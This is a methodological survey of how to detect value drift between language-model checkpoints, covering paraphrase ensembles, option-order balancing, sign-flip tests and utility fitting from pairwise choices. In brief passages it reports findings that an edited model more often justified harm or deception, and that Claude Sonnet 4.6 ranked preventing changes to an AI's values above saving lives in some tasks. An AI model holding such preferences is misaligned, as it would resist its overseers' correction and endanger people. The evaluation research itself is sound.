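Neither correction can fix p-values that are too small because the standard errors were underestimated. If all 20 probes share one wording of the instructions, and the new checkpoint responds to that wording differently, this single change may make many values, or even all 20, seem to drift together. The shifts will still be significant after correction because each p-value is tiny.

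Choosing among wordings after seeing the results has a similar effect. With a wording spread of 0.05, an evaluator who tries ten wordings and reports only the one with the largest rise adds an average of nearly eight points to the measured change. Messing describes a similar practice on leaderboards, where Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the highest-scoring one.

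Sometimes the evaluator doesn't know in advance which values to test. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose differences between two versions of a model, then test the proposals on data it hasn't seen. They collect both versions' answers to groups of related prompts and split the prompts in each group into a discovery set and a validation set. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the discovery set and describes in a sentence or two how the versions differ. Another model scores how well single answers from the validation set fit this description, without knowing which version wrote them. The description passes if the scores separate the two versions after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%.

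Pope and colleagues compared three modified models with their originals. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed in three runs.

| Modification | 135 groups of persona statements | 50 groups from BOLD, a set of prompts about people and groups | 15 groups from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
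| Editing ten facts in the weights | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The zero for the Harry Potter model suggests that the method doesn't produce false differences in personality. The model still differed on BOLD, where ten descriptions passed, mostly about vaguer and less accurate answers. The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" can miss a change that appears in free text. In the edited model, these probabilities barely moved on the persona questions, but its free-text answers more often endorsed dominance and justified harm or deception.

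A description passes if it helps to tell the versions apart, but Pope and colleagues caution that some of its clauses may be false. One sentence may combine a change of tone with a change of stance, and the tone alone might be enough to identify the version. An evaluator who reads "more willing to justify deception" still has to test that claim separately.

Splitting the data lets an evaluator look freely for unexpected changes, but it doesn't make a fixed list of tests more sensitive. Suppose the list has 100 values, each with 50 items in ten wordings, as in the worked example. Testing all of them with a Bonferroni correction gives a minimum detectable change of about 0.17. Suppose the evaluator instead uses 25 items per value to pick the four most suspicious values and the other 25 to test them. The correction is milder, but the smaller test has more error, so the minimum is about 0.18.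 Writing 50 new items to test each of the four values lowers the minimum to 0.13. Kaplan did something similar when he wrote new self-interest questions to follow up an alarming drop.

The validation set needs new wordings as well as new items, because new items alone don't protect against errors that the discovery and validation sets share. If both sets use the same wordings, a reaction to those wordings will appear in both and pass validation.

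## Paraphrase ensembles and balanced option orders

A paraphrase ensemble is a fixed set of rewordings of the same question, which an evaluator gives to every checkpoint. With ten wordings, the evaluator can measure ten differences between two checkpoints and see whether they agree.

An evaluator can reword each item separately or reword the instructions that surround every item, for example by replacing "Do you agree with this statement?" with "Is this statement right, in your view?". The wording of the instructions can shift the model's answers to all the items together, while the effects of separately written paraphrases mostly average out over many items, unless the paraphrases share a style.

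### Building the set

1. Write more candidate wordings than the test needs.
2. Remove any candidate that changes the meaning of the question or no longer fits the answer options.
3. Freeze the remaining set before either checkpoint answers.
4. Combine every wording with every option order, or with a balanced selection of orders.
5. Give both checkpoints exactly the same prompts, with the same sampling settings.
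6. Subtract the old checkpoint's score from the new one's separately for each wording, and report these differences as well as their average.

Whoever paraphrases a survey question needs to see its answer options. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paraphrased survey questions for a training set, and some of these questions were sentence fragments that the options complete. Given only the fragment for one question, GPT-5.6-Sol misread it and wrote five versions that the original options could not answer. Given the options as well, it wrote five usable versions. A smaller model then compared each paraphrase with the original and checked that the options still made sense as answers. For four questions, too few paraphrases passed, so the researchers wrote the missing ones themselves.

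Freezing the set of wordings prevents an evaluator from dropping some because they give unwelcome results. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) fixed its rules for excluding wordings before seeing any model's results. It kept 89 of 108 original-paraphrase pairs under these rules, and also scored all 108 to check whether the exclusions changed the results.

The scoring method also needs to stay the same between checkpoints. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested 35 versions of open models on 5,144 situations that involve conflicting values in *STONIC*. They stored every prompt with a hash, a short code that changes if any character in the prompt changes. They also froze five "semantic views", which are different ways of scoring the same free-text answers for ten basic values. Scoring with one view identified a value in 53% of the answers, while scoring with each of the other four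 identified one in 96% to 97%. An evaluator who changed views between checkpoints could therefore record a large shift even if the answers were identical.

### Balancing the option order

Suppose an item asks about a policy and has two options, "support" and "oppose". A checkpoint would pick "support" with probability $p$ if order had no effect, but putting an option first raises its probability by $a$. The checkpoint therefore picks "support" with probability $p+a$ when that option is first and $p-a$ when it is second. The average of the two results is $p$, and half their difference is $a$.

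| | "Support" first | "Support" second | Average | Position preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 70% | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| New checkpoint | 65% | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

An evaluator who always put "support" first would report a fall of five points, although support rose by ten. Balancing the option orders recovers the ten-point rise even though the position preference changed between checkpoints, because the preference cancels within each checkpoint.

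Training can change position preferences by more than this. Chetvergov and colleagues presented every pair of responses in both orders and found a significant position preference in all 18 model versions with enough usable answers. Some leaned towards option A and others away from it. The base version of Granite 3.3 8B picked A about 36% of the time, while the instruction-tuned version picked it about 61% of the time. The 36% figure is less certain because the base version gave usable choices for only about half of the main prompts.

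Chetvergov and colleagues tested whether models prefer their own earlier answers to answers written by others. They scored a pair as 1 or −1 if the model made the same choice in both orders, and as 0 if its choice changed with the order. They included the zeros in the average. Dropping those pairs would leave only the items on which the model has a firm preference, and these may differ from one checkpoint to the next.

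A simpler alternative is to randomise the order. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this, along with reporting how much the results depend on order. But random orders are rarely balanced in a small probe. With 50 items and a position preference of 20 points, the imbalance typically moves the average by about three points. Using both orders for every item removes this error.

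Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put each option in each position once. An ordered scale, such as one from "very important" to "not at all important", would look strange if scrambled, so evaluators can only reverse it. A tendency to pick the second option listed then pulls the average towards the middle of the scale instead of towards one end.

Balancing the option orders fully cancels a position preference only if the preference raises the probability of an answer in one order as much as it lowers it in the other, which is impossible near 0% or 100%. Suppose a model's log-odds of supporting a policy are 1 (73%), and a preference for the first option adds 2 when "support" is listed first and subtracts 2 when it is second. The model then picks "support" 95% of the time in the first order and 27% in the second, for an average of 61%. If training removes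 only the position preference, both orders give 73%, so the balanced score rises by 12 points even though the model's preference for the policy hasn't changed.

Evaluators should therefore still report the result for each order. Here the gap between the orders falls from 68 points to zero, which shows that the rise came from the order effect disappearing. Evaluators with access to the probabilities can avoid the problem by averaging the log-odds instead, which gives 1 at both checkpoints.

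Balanced scores contain almost no information about a model's values when the model nearly always picks the option in the same position. Before any post-training, the three base models that Liu and colleagues used picked the first option for at least 95% of the questions. On two-option items, such a model would get a balanced score near 50% whatever its values were. Liu and colleagues therefore left the base models out of their analysis of values.

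### A statistical test across wordings

After step 6, the evaluator has one difference per wording and needs to know whether the average difference could be due to chance. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) develops a test for this kind of data in simulated consumer surveys. A language model plays shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes. Each persona reads a customer's message, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and says whether it would be interested in buying the product. The survey compares this message with one about boots, using many wordings of each.

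The same design fits a comparison of checkpoints if the parts change roles:

| Consumer survey | Checkpoint comparison |
|---|---|
| Persona | Item |
| Message about sneakers or boots | Old or new checkpoint |
| Wording of a message, given to every persona | Wording of the instructions, used with every item |
| Repeated answer | Replicate |

In the statistical model that Helm and Priebe propose, the log-odds that persona $i$ says yes to wording $j$ of a message are a sum of four parts:

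$$\theta_i + \beta x + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x$ is 0 for message A and 1 for message B, $\theta_i$ is the persona's general readiness to say yes, and $\beta$ is the real difference between the messages. The shared wording effect $u_j$ moves all the personas in the same direction, while $\varepsilon_{ij}$ affects only one persona. Helm and Priebe call the shared part of the wording variance $\rho$ and tried to estimate it for ten models from the Mistral-3 and Qwen-3 families. In nine of them, $\rho$ was between 0.09 and 0.48 and clearly above zero in each. They could not estimate $\rho$ for the tenth model because it always answered yes.

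The check for false alarms split 50 wordings of the sneaker message into two halves and tested whether the halves differed. Both halves were about the same product, so any significant result was a false alarm. The check used the sign test, which counts how many personas lean each way, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for how far each one leans. Both tests should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but in some set-ups they did so more than 80% of the time.

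The tests fail because they treat personas as independent. If one half happens to contain more persuasive wordings, most of the 50 personas will lean towards it for the same reason, but the sign test counts them as 50 separate pieces of evidence. Adding more personas makes the false result look stronger.

Helm and Priebe propose a test that treats each wording as one observation. For each wording, the test averages the difference between the two messages over all personas. If the messages don't differ, each average is equally likely to be positive or negative. The test therefore flips the signs of the averages in every possible combination, or in a large random sample of combinations, and recalculates the overall mean each time. The p-value is the share of combinations in which the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

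Suppose six wordings show that support rose between two checkpoints by 12, 9, 15, 4, 11 and 3 points, a mean of 9. A sign-flip test recalculates the mean for all 64 combinations of plus and minus signs on these changes. Only two combinations, all plus and all minus, give a mean at least as far from zero as 9, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. If the last wording had shown a fall of 3 points instead, the mean would be 8, four combinations would give a mean at least that far from zero, and the p-value would be 0.0625. On the split sneaker wordings, excluding the model that always answered yes, this test raised false alarms in 1% to 8% of samples, depending on the model and the design.

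### What carries over to checkpoints

The false alarms in the experiment arose because each side had its own wordings, so the rate of over 80% doesn't apply to two checkpoints that receive the same wordings. In the formula above, messages A and B share the same $u_j$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$, so if $\beta$ is zero, the wording effects cancel and the two probabilities are identical. The proof that the sign test fails doesn't account for this, because it relies on correlations between the personas' answers, not between the differences in each persona's answers under A and B. The false alarms are a strong reason to give both checkpoints the same wordings.

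When both checkpoints are given the same wordings, the remaining risk is that some wordings affect one checkpoint more than the other. In the previous section's worked example, these effects had a standard deviation of 0.05. With effects of that size and 500 items in ten wordings, a test based only on the spread across items would raise a false alarm about 25% of the time.

The sign-flip test has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the choice of items. In the model Helm and Priebe use, $\beta$ is the same for every persona. But training may raise support on some items and lower it on others. If the probe includes more items that rose, the differences for all the wordings will be too high, and the sign-flip test will count this as a real change. With the worked example's 50 items and ten wordings, it would report a change roughly three times in ten even if support on items of that kind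 had not moved in general.

A significant result from the sign-flip test therefore supports a claim about these particular items under any wording of the instructions. To extend the claim to similar items, evaluators need a standard error that accounts for variation across both items and wordings.

### The smallest useful number of wordings

With $M$ wordings there are $2^M$ combinations of signs. The observed combination and the one with every sign flipped always count towards the p-value, so the p-value can't be smaller than $2/2^M$.

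| Wordings | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2/32 = 0.0625 |
| 6 | 2/64 = 0.031 |
| 10 | 2/1024 = 0.002 |

With five wordings, a test at the 5% level cannot detect a change, however large. With six, it can detect one only if the scores on all six shift in the same direction. An evaluator who tests 20 values with a Bonferroni correction needs p-values below 0.0025, which requires at least ten wordings.

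This contradicts Helm and Priebe's theorem that the test's power approaches 100% as the number of personas grows, for any fixed number of wordings, even one. Their proof relies on the critical value being smaller than the observed difference in the limit. But with five wordings, the average of the random signs is exactly 1 or −1 in 6.25% of cases, so the 5% critical value equals the observed difference and the test doesn't reject. At the 5% level, the theorem can hold only for six or more wordings.

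Yet Helm and Priebe report rejection rates as high as 67% with five wordings, which an exact test can't produce. They sample the combinations of signs at random, so an estimated p-value can fall below 0.05 by luck, but with 1,000 samples this would happen only about 6% of the time. The program may have left out combinations that tie with the observed mean, which would give a p-value of 0 whenever all five wordings agree.

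The same problem affects the evidence for using many wordings. The table shows how often the test, run with 50 personas, detected a difference between sneakers and boots. The last two columns require the same number of answers.

| Model | 5 wordings, 5 replicates | 5 wordings, 20 replicates | 20 wordings, 5 replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-3 14B | 49% | 49% | 100% |
| Mistral-3 8B | 16% | 16% | 67% |
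| Qwen-3 32B | 28% | 29% | 90% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 4% | 3% | 7% |

Quadrupling the number of wordings helped a great deal in most models, while quadrupling the number of replicates made almost no difference. An exact test would have given 0% in both columns with five wordings, so correcting the error would only widen the gap. The gain would probably be smaller for two checkpoints, because the sneaker and boot messages had to be worded differently, which added wording noise to average out.

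### When two wordings ask the same question

All of these calculations assume that the wordings are equivalent. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines two questions as equivalent if people could use them interchangeably in the same context and they have the same implications and assumptions. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" and "Should we reduce immigration?" are not equivalent by this definition, because someone could reasonably answer no to the first and yes to the second. If a checkpoint's answers changed on only one of them, the difference could reflect a real change in its position on that question.

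Automatic checks miss many faults in paraphrases. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people judge 4,452 paraphrases written by two language models, then tuned automatic filters to match these judgments. When the filters accepted a paraphrase, people agreed 93% of the time if it used a more formal style, but only 43% of the time if it switched between active and passive voice. Similarity scores can also be too lenient. Liu and colleagues' method accepted "Please elect the statement that more nearly reflects your personal views", where "elect" had replaced "select". People can check ten versions of the instructions in minutes, and even 500 reworded items are few enough to read.

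Paraphrases should keep the same answer options, because changing them may create a different scale. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey item and found that models consistently preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important". Even capitalising "God" sometimes changed the answers. Messing also requires all wordings to keep the same task, answer format and amount of reasoning.

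Wordings from a single author may be too similar. A Mistral model wrote and checked all the messages in the sneaker study, and 47 of the 50 wordings begin with "I", "I'd" or "I'm". Some differ by one word, such as "I want to buy some new sneakers" and "I want to buy some new trainers". If the effects of ten wordings have an average correlation of 0.3, their mean is only as precise as the mean of about 2.7 independent wordings, from $10/(1+9\times0.3)$. The sign-flip test doesn't account for this correlation, so the effects of six near-copies of one sentence could easily all have the same sign and give a p-value of 0.031.

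Using paraphrases from several authors should reduce the overlap. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) drew paraphrases of answer choices from a pool written by Claude, GPT and Gemini models. As the number of paraphrases increased, the gap between one large model's English and Spanish scores on a science test fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points. Models trained on similar text may still share habits, so people should write some of the paraphrases. Chataigner and colleagues add that unguided paraphrases differ from the way real users write, and that mixing all types can hide an effect specific to one style or dialect. Recording each paraphrase's type lets an evaluator check for such effects.

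There is little reason to search for one ideal wording instead of using several paraphrases. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 model-grader prompts on features such as length, sentence structure and choice of verb. None of these features consistently made different graders agree more.

### Separating wording effects from random variation

Repeated runs of the same wording show how much of the difference between two wordings could come from sampling alone.

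*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) compares languages instead of checkpoints, but the problem is the same. The researchers gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire, four times in each language. GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 units further right on economic questions in Spanish than in English. The difference disappeared when the researchers reworded both versions by machine-translating them into German and back.

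Chance is an unlikely explanation. The differences between languages had standard deviations of at most 1.09 units across the original runs, so an average of four runs should usually be within about half a unit of its long-run value, though the original and reworded versions ran in separate sessions, which may have added some variation. GPT-3.5's answers to individual statements under the two wordings still had a correlation of about 0.8 in both languages. A high correlation between wordings therefore doesn't show that a difference in averages will persist after rewording, because shifting every answer by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged.

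Rewording can also affect which answers an evaluator can use. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, had eight small models sort 4,000 news excerpts by topic and reply in a strict data format. Qwen2.5-7B chose the same topic in all three runs of the original prompt for 98% of the excerpts. Its choice under each of three paraphrases matched its choice under the original for 94% to 95%. But two of the paraphrases cut the share of replies with readable data from 99% to 31%. If a similar drop occurred at only one of two checkpoints being compared, their value-probe scores would come from different sets of items. Evaluators should report the share of usable answers for each wording at each checkpoint.

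### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator can collect $B$ answers from each checkpoint, divided among $N$ items, $M$ wordings and $K$ replicates, so that $B = NMK$. In the variance formula from the previous section, replicate noise contributes $2\sigma_e^2/(NMK)$, which equals $2\sigma_e^2/B$ however the evaluator divides the answers. Only adding items or wordings reduces the other terms, so the best design uses each prompt once.

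With $K=1$, the evaluator still has to choose between items and wordings. The main terms are $\delta_I^2/N$ and $\delta_W^2/M$, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$\frac{N}{M} = \frac{\delta_I^2}{\delta_W^2}$$

In the worked example, the variance of the change is 0.044 between items and 0.0025 between wordings, so the probe should have about 18 times as many items as wordings. The table compares three ways to use roughly 500 answers per checkpoint.

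| Items | Wordings | Replicates | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 10 | about 0.060 |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 0.034 |
| 83 | 6 | 1 | 0.031 |

The formula alone gives five wordings and about 94 items, but the sign-flip test requires at least six wordings. Balancing the option orders doesn't have to add runs if the evaluator already planned two replicates, because each replicate can use a different order.

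This also explains why studies give different advice. In simulations, Helm and Priebe got the most power by using ten times as many wordings as personas. Their model assumes the real difference is the same for every persona, so $\delta_I$ is zero and extra personas add little. Messing found the reverse on MMLU, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score and wording for less than 3%. The best plan there was to use all the available questions before adding wordings. Asking each question three times in one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same budget.

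New items are often harder to write than new instructions, and a topic may have only a few dozen good items. Once an evaluator runs out of items, extra wordings are the next best use of the budget, as long as they are distinct and pass the checks on meaning. Replicates are still useful in a pilot, because having at least two answers to each prompt lets the evaluator separate random variation from the effects of wording.

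## Tasks that make the model choose

A survey lets a language model rate every value as important. If a model gives both honesty and kindness the top mark, an evaluator can't tell which it would give up when the two conflict. A forced choice between two options provides that information and is less affected by a habit of agreeing with every statement or picking the middle of a scale. But to compare two checkpoints this way, the evaluator has to turn thousands of separate choices into scores, and that step can make the model's values appear to change when they haven't.

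### From pairwise choices to a utility scale

To place many outcomes on one scale, researchers assume that each has a hidden score, its utility, and that the gap between two utilities determines how often the language model picks one outcome over the other. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of picking outcome $i$ over outcome $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

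The gap $\theta_i-\theta_j$ is the log-odds of picking $i$ over $j$. If a language model picks A over B 60% of the time, the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. If it also picks B over C 60% of the time, the two gaps add up to 0.81, so the formula predicts the model will pick A over C 69% of the time. A program searches for the utilities that make all the observed choices most probable, and researchers check its predictions on pairs they left out of the fit.

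*Utility Engineering* uses the Thurstone formula, which gives each outcome a normal distribution of utility. The probability of choosing one outcome over another is the probability that a random draw from its distribution is the higher of the two. With equal variances, this formula also predicts 69% for A over C. Giving each outcome its own variance lets the formula describe outcomes that the language model judges less consistently than others.

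Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 500 outcomes and 23 language models. The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and by default they asked about roughly 9,000 of them, ten times in each option order. After each batch, their program refitted the utilities and picked new pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had seldom appeared. GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted its preferred outcome in 92.0% of the pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for random answers. Preference cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, made up less than 1% of the triples sampled from the largest models.

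GPT-4o's average confidence, the share of answers that went to the favoured outcome, was 90.3%. Random answers scored 58.7% because 20 coin flips rarely split ten to ten. The measure therefore depends on the number of replicates, which must be the same at both checkpoints.

These results show that large models' choices are far from random. They don't show that finer preferences are stable, because many of the pairs are easy choices. The list includes outcomes as different as an asteroid causing global devastation and the gift of a kayak.

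### What pooling the option orders hides

Mazeika and colleagues pool the answers from both option orders, so a model that always answers "A" gets a choice probability of 50%, which they interpret as indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always chose the money when offered $10,000 and always chose the car when offered $1,000. Pooling also made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices in a wide range of models.

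This is good evidence that position matters most when a model has no clear preference. But pooling doesn't fully cancel a position preference that only partly overrides the content, as in the earlier example where the position preference lowered a balanced score from 73% to 61%. If training removes such a position preference, the utilities spread out even though the model's preferences between the outcomes haven't changed.

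### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) that a single ranking plus noise can't explain models' choices. They asked seven open models to choose between the items in every pair from four sets of 50, including jokes and people in self-driving-car dilemmas. Suppose a model has a single ranking and the same kind of noise on every item. If it picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The models broke this rule more than chance allows in nearly every test, even when the researchers kept the wording and option order fixed.

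This conflicts less than it seems to with the rarity of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. A model that chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 55% of the time breaks the rule without forming a cycle. The Thurstone formula can also break the rule when outcomes have different variances, which Mazeika and colleagues allow. But the formula can't produce a cycle, and Chawla and colleagues report one in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

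They propose that each answer follows one of several rankings, each with a fixed probability of being used. Assuming several rankings often predicted new choices better than assuming one. For the car dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1.0 in Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 in DeepSeek-R1 14B. However, in simulated data, the method recovered five rankings less accurately than four.

### When a model becomes more decisive

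An evaluator can't simply subtract one checkpoint's utilities from another's, because the two sets of utilities don't share a zero point or a unit. The zero point is arbitrary because the formulas use only differences between utilities, and the unit depends on how consistently the model chooses.

Suppose that from one checkpoint to another, every 60% preference rises to 80%. The log-odds rise from 0.41 to 1.39, so every gap between these utilities becomes 3.4 times as large, but the ranking stays the same. The model has become more decisive, but the choices alone can't show whether it now favours its preferred outcomes more strongly or just chooses less erratically.

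In the Thurstone formula, multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every probability unchanged, so the fitting program has to set the unit by convention. Fixing the average noise makes the utilities spread out by a factor of about three, while fixing the spread of the utilities leaves them unchanged and shrinks the noise instead. With identical data, one evaluator could therefore report a large change in utilities and another could report none.

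Sampling settings can have the same effect. When a model answers with a single token, dividing the temperature by 3.4 multiplies the log-odds by 3.4. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.29 would turn a 60% preference into an 80% one without changing the weights.

Evaluators should therefore compare choice rates, rankings and decisiveness separately. In the table, both new checkpoints differ from the old one, but only the second has a different ranking.

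| Checkpoint | A over B | B over C | A over C | Ranking | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 60% | 69% | A, B, C | 63% |
| New, more decisive | 80% | 80% | 94% | A, B, C | 85% |
| New, reordered | 40% | 69% | 60% | B, A, C | 63% |

With many outcomes, an evaluator can plot the new utilities against the old ones and fit a line. The slope measures the change in decisiveness, and an outcome far from the line has gained or lost value relative to the others. Noise in the old utilities flattens the slope, so this works only if the evaluator has collected enough answers from both checkpoints.

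If a model's answers follow several rankings, the rate at which it chooses A over B could also rise from 60% to 80% between checkpoints because more of its answers follow a ranking with A above B. Greater decisiveness would move every preference away from 50%, whereas a shift between rankings would mainly affect pairs that the rankings order differently.

Choice rates for single pairs are too noisy to interpret alone. With 20 answers per checkpoint, a rise from 60% to 80% has a standard error of 14 points, so it could easily be chance. In Mazeika and colleagues' design, each outcome appears in about 36 pairs, which makes its average choice rate much more precise. But their program picks pairs based on earlier answers, so two checkpoints would get different pairs. To measure drift, an evaluator should fix the list of pairs in advance.

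Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models on one set of preferences and then another, and measured how much more probable the preferred response was than the rejected one. In one case this margin barely changed on average, even though it grew for 47.5% of pairs and presumably shrank for most of the others.

A common reference outcome can give utility scales the same zero, but not the same unit. Even then, utilities may change because a model's beliefs do. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that believes cancer has been cured may assign little utility to news of a cure. Training on newer text could shift utilities this way without changing what the model favours.

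### Allowing the model not to choose

*Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives $N$ and fitted a utility curve for each country, $U(N) = a\ln N + b$. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. The exponential can make a modest preference look extreme. With $a = 0.2$, a utility gap of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one. If the variances of the two utilities add up to 1, a model with that gap picks the favoured country only 68% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal.

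Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, some countries scored higher than others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose that option in every comparison.

This is strong evidence against saying without qualification that GPT-4o values some lives more than others, but it doesn't show that the forced choices were meaningless. Post-training may have taught the model to declare all lives equal, and Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences when asked outright. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they didn't test the ten-to-one figure.

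If a model always answers "No preference" or always picks the first option, its score can stay the same while its tendencies change. Forcing the model to choose may reveal a small shift earlier, but that shift may matter little in ordinary use, where the model is usually free not to take a side. Evaluators should report both how often a model declines to choose and which way it leans when it has to choose.

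Neutral answers also affect whether a model's stated values match its choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they put first, and used the answers to rank 16 values. They then ranked the same values using the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In some versions, the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings.

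| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| In neither task | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only for stated values | Higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both tasks | Near zero or negative for many models |

Letting a model answer neutrally when asked about its stated values removes weak preferences, and the remaining ones better match its choices in the dilemmas. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well can remove nearly all the data. Mahajan and colleagues excluded only models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, so as few as about 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas could determine a ranking of 16 values. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 16 values has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so negative correlations aren't surprising.

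If a new checkpoint outputs "Depends" more often, the agreement between its stated values and its choices could fall sharply even if every remaining preference is the same.

### Choices in a hiring decision or a news article

Models remain sensitive to format even when asked to make a practical decision. Khan and colleagues, who had found large format effects in survey answers, also tested models in simulated hiring. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with contrasting cultural values, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs.

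Rating the letters side by side instead of separately changed the average preference by up to 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1. By the same kind of measure, casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach had an effect of up to 0.37, and asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of up to 0.77. The roles may not be equivalent, since an applicant and a manager could reasonably want different letters, but the effect of asking for reasons is harder to dismiss.

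In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task in which models made choices. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices, either with no stated purpose or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. The researchers counted how often two versions of the prompt gave significantly different preferences.

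| What changed | Models | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Writing task | All five | 111 of 300 (37%) |
| Writing task | Llama 3.3 70B | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | Llama 3.3 70B | 8 of 150 (5%) |

Temperature produced about as many significant differences as chance alone would at the 5% level, and paraphrasing did not produce clearly more. The writing task had a much larger effect.

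A second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, with "no change" set to zero in every writing task. The overall ranking was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing changes to an AI's values ranked above six of these seven outcomes in the school essay, two in the video script and none in the other tasks.

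The ratio between two outcomes' utilities doesn't depend on the unit, so Trhlik and colleagues used it as an exchange rate. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure overstates the typical difference between two tasks, which was a factor of 1.55 on average, because the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates can be far apart even when nothing has changed. Ratios also become unstable when one utility is close to zero, which may explain why the rates for a tenth of the pairs varied by a factor of about 22 or more.

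Choice tasks give more consistent results when only the form of the question changes. Trhlik and colleagues cite an audit in which GPT-4o-mini made the same choice between two places 97% of the time after the options were swapped. In their own country experiment, where models reasoned before choosing, the figure was about 80%. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels and prompts that began with unrelated software code. The writing tasks may change the question itself, since a model that picks a different country for a video script may be judging what suits the audience.

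A preference that stays consistent when the options are swapped may not carry over to another task. Giving both checkpoints the same writing task cancels the task's effect only if both respond to it in the same way, and models differ in how sensitive they are to the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and Llama 3.1 8B the least. An evaluator who wants to claim that a value has changed in general should include several tasks and treat the choice of task as a source of error, like the choice of wording.

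### Ten models with nearly the same profile

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading language models make very similar choices. The study turned each of 3,000 Reddit dilemmas into five questions, and each question offered four actions that reflect different values. A model's profile shows how often it picks each of ten values, such as benevolence, tradition and power. The profiles of ten models, five American and five Chinese, correlated with one another at 0.99 to 1.00, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

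The models may really give similar advice, but the test material could also produce this result. In one dilemma, a separated father wants to take his three-year-old to his new partner's house. The mother can insist on being consulted, propose a meeting to clarify what they agreed, focus on the child's enjoyment or remind the father of family traditions. Most sensible advisers might propose the meeting whatever their values. If the actions written for some values are usually better advice, almost everyone will get a similar profile. The average human profile correlated at 0.99 with the models' average, which fits this explanation.

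The contrast with individual people is partly due to chance error. Each person answered about 107 questions, so the share for each value has a standard error of about 3 points. With 15,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.2 points for most of the models. This difference alone would make people's profiles look much more varied than the models'.

The task can detect a large, explicit change in a model's values. When Huang and colleagues told four models to act as someone who strongly held a particular value, the models picked the matching action in well over 80% of the questions, compared with 25% by chance. These results don't show whether the task can also detect a shift of two or three points.

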